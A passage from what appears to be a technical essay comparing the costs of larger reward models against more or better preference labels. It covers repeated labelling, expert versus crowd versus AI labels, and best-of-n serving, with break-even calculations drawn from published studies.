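In reinforcement learning, scoring responses costs little, and the expense ends with training. With best-of-n at deployment, the developer pays for scoring on every query, and also for the policy to write all n responses, which can cost more than scoring them. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 A100-hours to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with their proxy and gold models. That is 42 minutes of GPU time per prompt, with models of no more than 7 billion parameters. A service that uses best-of-1,000 already spends heavily, so a larger reward model may add only a modest percentage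 to its costs.

A developer could also use the 8-billion-parameter model to narrow 1,000 responses to ten, then use the 70-billion-parameter model to pick the best of those. This would take about 44 GPU-seconds instead of 350, but the larger model can't recover a good response that the smaller one discarded.

### When no larger pretrained model exists

Everything so far assumes that the developer can download or already owns a pretrained model of the right size. Coste and colleagues object that a larger model isn't always available, in which case somebody has to pretrain one. They recommend ensembles partly because an ensemble only needs several rounds of fine-tuning on an existing model.

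A common rule of thumb is to pretrain on at least 20 tokens per parameter, which is 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. By the 6-operations rule, that takes about 408,000 GPU-hours and costs \$1.1 million. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost \$12 million. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling the model's size quadruples the cost.

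With human labels at \$1 each, comparisons are now clearly cheaper than pretraining at the dialogue exchange rate, since \$175,000 of comparisons gives the same accuracy as at least \$1.1 million of pretraining. At the summarization rate, the matching comparisons cost \$3.4 million, so pretraining is cheaper at the lower estimate of its cost but not at the higher one.

This case has become less common since Coste and colleagues wrote in 2023, because developers can now download many large pretrained models. It still applies when a laboratory wants a reward model larger than any model it has access to, or works in a field where general language models are a poor starting point. A laboratory that has just pretrained a large policy can reuse that model for the reward model and pay only for fine-tuning.

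### New comparisons against repeated labels

A developer can also improve accuracy by asking several people about each pair. If each label is wrong with probability 25% and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$0.25^3 + 3(0.25)^2(0.75) = 15.6\%.$$

By the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for random errors, a single label with a 25% error rate is worth 0.25 clean labels. The majority vote of three such labels on one pair is worth 0.47 clean labels, while using the three labels on three new pairs would be worth 0.75.

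Repetition can still win if pairs are expensive to prepare, because the second and third labels reuse a pair that the developer has already paid for. Let $a = 1-2\varepsilon$ be the signal left in one label. A majority of three has signal $a(3-a^2)/2$, so it is worth $R = (3-a^2)^2/4$ times as much as a single label. If preparing a pair costs as much as $x$ labels, the two plans give equal value for money when $R/(3+x) = 1/(1+x)$, or

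$$x = \frac{3-R}{R-1}.$$

With 25% errors, $R$ is 1.89 and the break-even point is about 1.25 labels. Collecting a third label only when the first two disagree gives the same majority and costs less. At this error rate, it takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair.

| Error rate of one label | Error rate of the majority | Break-even with three labels on every pair | Break-even with a third label only after disagreement |
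|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 15% | 6.1% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 15.6% | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| 35% | 28.2% | 0.79 | 0.30 |

When people label short chatbot answers for \$1 each, preparing a pair costs about a cent, and new comparisons are a better use of money than repeated labels at every error rate in the table. Labeling the same pair again makes more sense if a specialist spends half an hour writing each question, if each response comes from a long and expensive run of a coding agent, or if the developer has run out of suitable prompts. Repeated labels are also worth more than estimated here if wrong labels do more harm than just reducing the dataset's effective size, and the gold-reward results with 25% noise are slight evidence that they do.

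Some experimental evidence, though not from preference data, supports spreading labels out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studies how well a few annotators' votes predict the rest of a panel. In simulations at 15 budget levels, spreading votes evenly over items always beat concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of those levels. In three labelled datasets, a second extra vote improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first.

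### When the errors aren't independent

A majority vote only removes mistakes that labellers don't share. If 60% of labellers prefer the worse response because it is longer, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time. New comparisons from the same people will contain the same mistake, so the developer should instead spend on clearer instructions, better tools or different labellers.

Labeling a pair three times with the same AI model mostly repeats the same mistakes, even when prices favor repeated labeling. At the GPT-4o prices in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, writing two 400-token responses costs about 0.9 cents, and reading the finished pair to label it costs about 0.25 cents. Preparing a pair therefore costs more than three labels, which is well past the break-even point for repeated labeling at 25% error. Using three different models is better to the extent that their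 mistakes differ.

Unequal difficulty also makes it less useful to label each pair several times. In the earlier example, where half the labels are perfect and half are coin tosses, taking the majority of three labels leaves the error rate at 25%, because the majority of three coin tosses is still random. The extra labels do help identify the doubtful pairs, because two labels disagree on half of the coin-toss pairs and on none of the others.

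Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, ask which item should get the next label. In their toy example, one item has two matching labels, another has one label each way, and a third has a single label. If every level of ambiguity is equally likely before any labels arrive, one more label raises expected accuracy on the split item from 50% to 69%. It doesn't raise expected accuracy on the other two, because it can only confirm the current answer or produce a tie. They also advise setting aside a few very ambiguous items when money is short.

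That method maximizes the number of correct labels, which is slightly different from the best goal for training a reward model. The split pairs are often near-ties, where choosing the wrong response lowers true quality only a little. A developer who follows the rule strictly could spend much of the budget on pairs that hardly matter.

### A buyer who pays experts

Suppose a medical company buys 10,000 comparisons from specialists at the assumed price of \$25 each, or \$250,000 in total. Training a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of an 8-billion one costs \$7 more. Getting the same gain from more data would take another 17,500 comparisons at the dialogue rate, which would cost about \$438,000. The company should therefore start with the largest pretrained model it can use. A company with only 1,000 comparisons should probably buy more labels first, since Gao and colleagues found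 that a larger reward model helped little with fewer than about 2,000.

A team should consider whether it needs experts for every pair. An expert who is right 95% of the time gives a label worth 0.81 of an error-free one. That label costs \$25, which would also buy 25 crowd labels on different pairs. If crowdworkers are right 75% of the time, those are worth 6.25 error-free labels. Assuming random errors, the expert is the better buy only if crowd accuracy is below about 59%. Crowd accuracy could easily be that low on medical questions, and crowdworkers may also share misconceptions that no number of labels would remove. The team could sensibly send ordinary questions of tone and clarity to the crowd and questions of fact to experts.

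Choosing pairs carefully is also worthwhile at this price. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses a method from the design of experiments to pick the comparisons that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward model. The best versions consistently beat the other selection methods, both in ranking responses and in the reward of best-of-n picks. The paper recommends labelling in small batches and retraining after each. Retraining is quick in its setup because only a small network on top of a fixed language model needs training, which takes a few minutes with 10,000 labels.

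*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also finds large savings when ranking 100 items. An adaptive method that chooses informative pairs did best across most of the budget range, and the standard Bradley-Terry approach overtook it only after more than 17,500 comparisons. But 100 items form only 4,950 distinct pairs, so some pairs must be repeated when the budget exceeds that number. Preference datasets contain far more responses and rarely compare the same one many times, so the saving may not carry over.

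### A buyer who uses AI labels

If labels cost 1 cent each, the smaller model needs another 175,000 comparisons, costing about \$1,750, to match the larger one at the dialogue rate. The larger model costs \$71 more to train, plus \$236 for every million responses it scores, so it is cheaper until the developer has scored about 7 million responses, or about 140 million at the summarization rate. The larger model is still cheaper for an ordinary training run of a million responses, though by much less than when people supply the labels.

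The amounts are so small that label accuracy probably matters more than either purchase. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Buying more labels doesn't remove bias. *HRLAIF* reports that a multi-stage labelling procedure for mathematics and multiple-choice questions raised overall label accuracy by 9.75%, while the price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. For a labeller that starts at 75% accuracy, a gain of that size would make each label worth at least 1.7 times as much under the random-error rule.

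The \$1,750 could instead buy 1,750 human labels. That is too few to add much to a large training set, but enough to measure the reward model's agreement with people to within about two percentage points, which would show whether the AI labels had trained it to reward things people don't want. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* uses human labels for 15% of its training data and has the reward model label the rest. The estimated cost is 10 cents per sample, and the paper reports results comparable to full human labelling.

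### A buyer who serves best-of-n

For a company that runs best-of-n on every query, the number of responses it expects to score matters most. For a starting point of an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 100,000 comparisons, the table shows the number of scored responses above which buying more labels is cheaper than moving to a 70-billion-parameter model.

| Price per label | Dialogue exchange rate | Summarization exchange rate |
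|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (AI) | 7 million | 140 million |
| \$1 (human) | 740 million | 14 billion |
| \$25 (expert, assumed) | 19 billion | 360 billion |

A service that uses best-of-1,000 to answer a million queries a day has to score a billion responses a day. With human labels, it would pass the break-even point on the first day at the dialogue rate and after about two weeks at the summarization rate. Its operator should keep the reward model small and spend on comparisons and label accuracy. With best-of-16, the same service would take about seven weeks to break even at the dialogue rate and about two and a half years at the summarization rate.

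These break-even points rise as the dataset grows. Because accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a company that already has a million would need ten times as many new comparisons to match the gain from the same increase in reward-model size. Each label costs the same as before, so the larger reward model is again the better buy unless the company scores ten times as many responses.

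### Studies of labelling budgets

No published study appears to jointly optimize model size, number of comparisons and label accuracy for peak gold reward at a given cost. Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, say that nobody had yet considered the economic value of a preference dataset. They propose buying feedback through an auction and report that it is cost-effective, but an auction addresses what to pay for labels, not how many to buy.

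Liu and colleagues give the most practical advice, which is to divide the budget among verified human labels, AI labels guided by those human labels, and automatic filtering. Their example assumes these cost 50 cents, 5 cents and 1 cent per pair, with a budget of \$50,000. They suggest spending \$25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs. This exceeds the budget, because the 500,000 AI labels alone would use the remaining \$25,000. Buying 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided AI labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs would cost \$50,000.

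The target in the example is to match the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one, which took about 290,000 cleaned pairs. The suggested stopping point is when another million pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score. The recipe leaves out training costs, but this matters little because one pass over 290,000 pairs would cost about \$26 at 8 billion parameters. The more serious limitation is that the recipe targets a benchmark score and fixes the reward model's size, so it can't show whether a larger model would have reached the target with fewer labels.

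*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out an exact optimum for a related problem. Two AI models each guess an answer, and the developer can pay one unit to learn which guess is closer to the true answer, or more to learn the true answer itself. The method chooses what to buy for each item to minimize the variance of the final estimate. Some true answers are always necessary, because an estimate based only on comparisons of guesses can stay wrong however many the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding if they provide enough information for their price. The formula doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because it is designed to estimate a statistical quantity, such as how strongly hedging in online requests relates to politeness. But the result supports buying at least some expensive labels when the cheap ones may be biased.

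Tang and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a computing budget between prompts and responses when estimating how good a policy is. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, their error bound is proportional to $(1+1/\sqrt{K})/\sqrt{n}$. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ to process and each response costs $c_r$, minimizing the bound at a fixed total cost gives

$$K = \left(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\right)^{2/3},$$

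or one response if that is larger. When a prompt costs eight times as much as a response, the best choice is four responses per prompt. Repeated labels follow similar logic, since both are worth buying only when the item itself is expensive.
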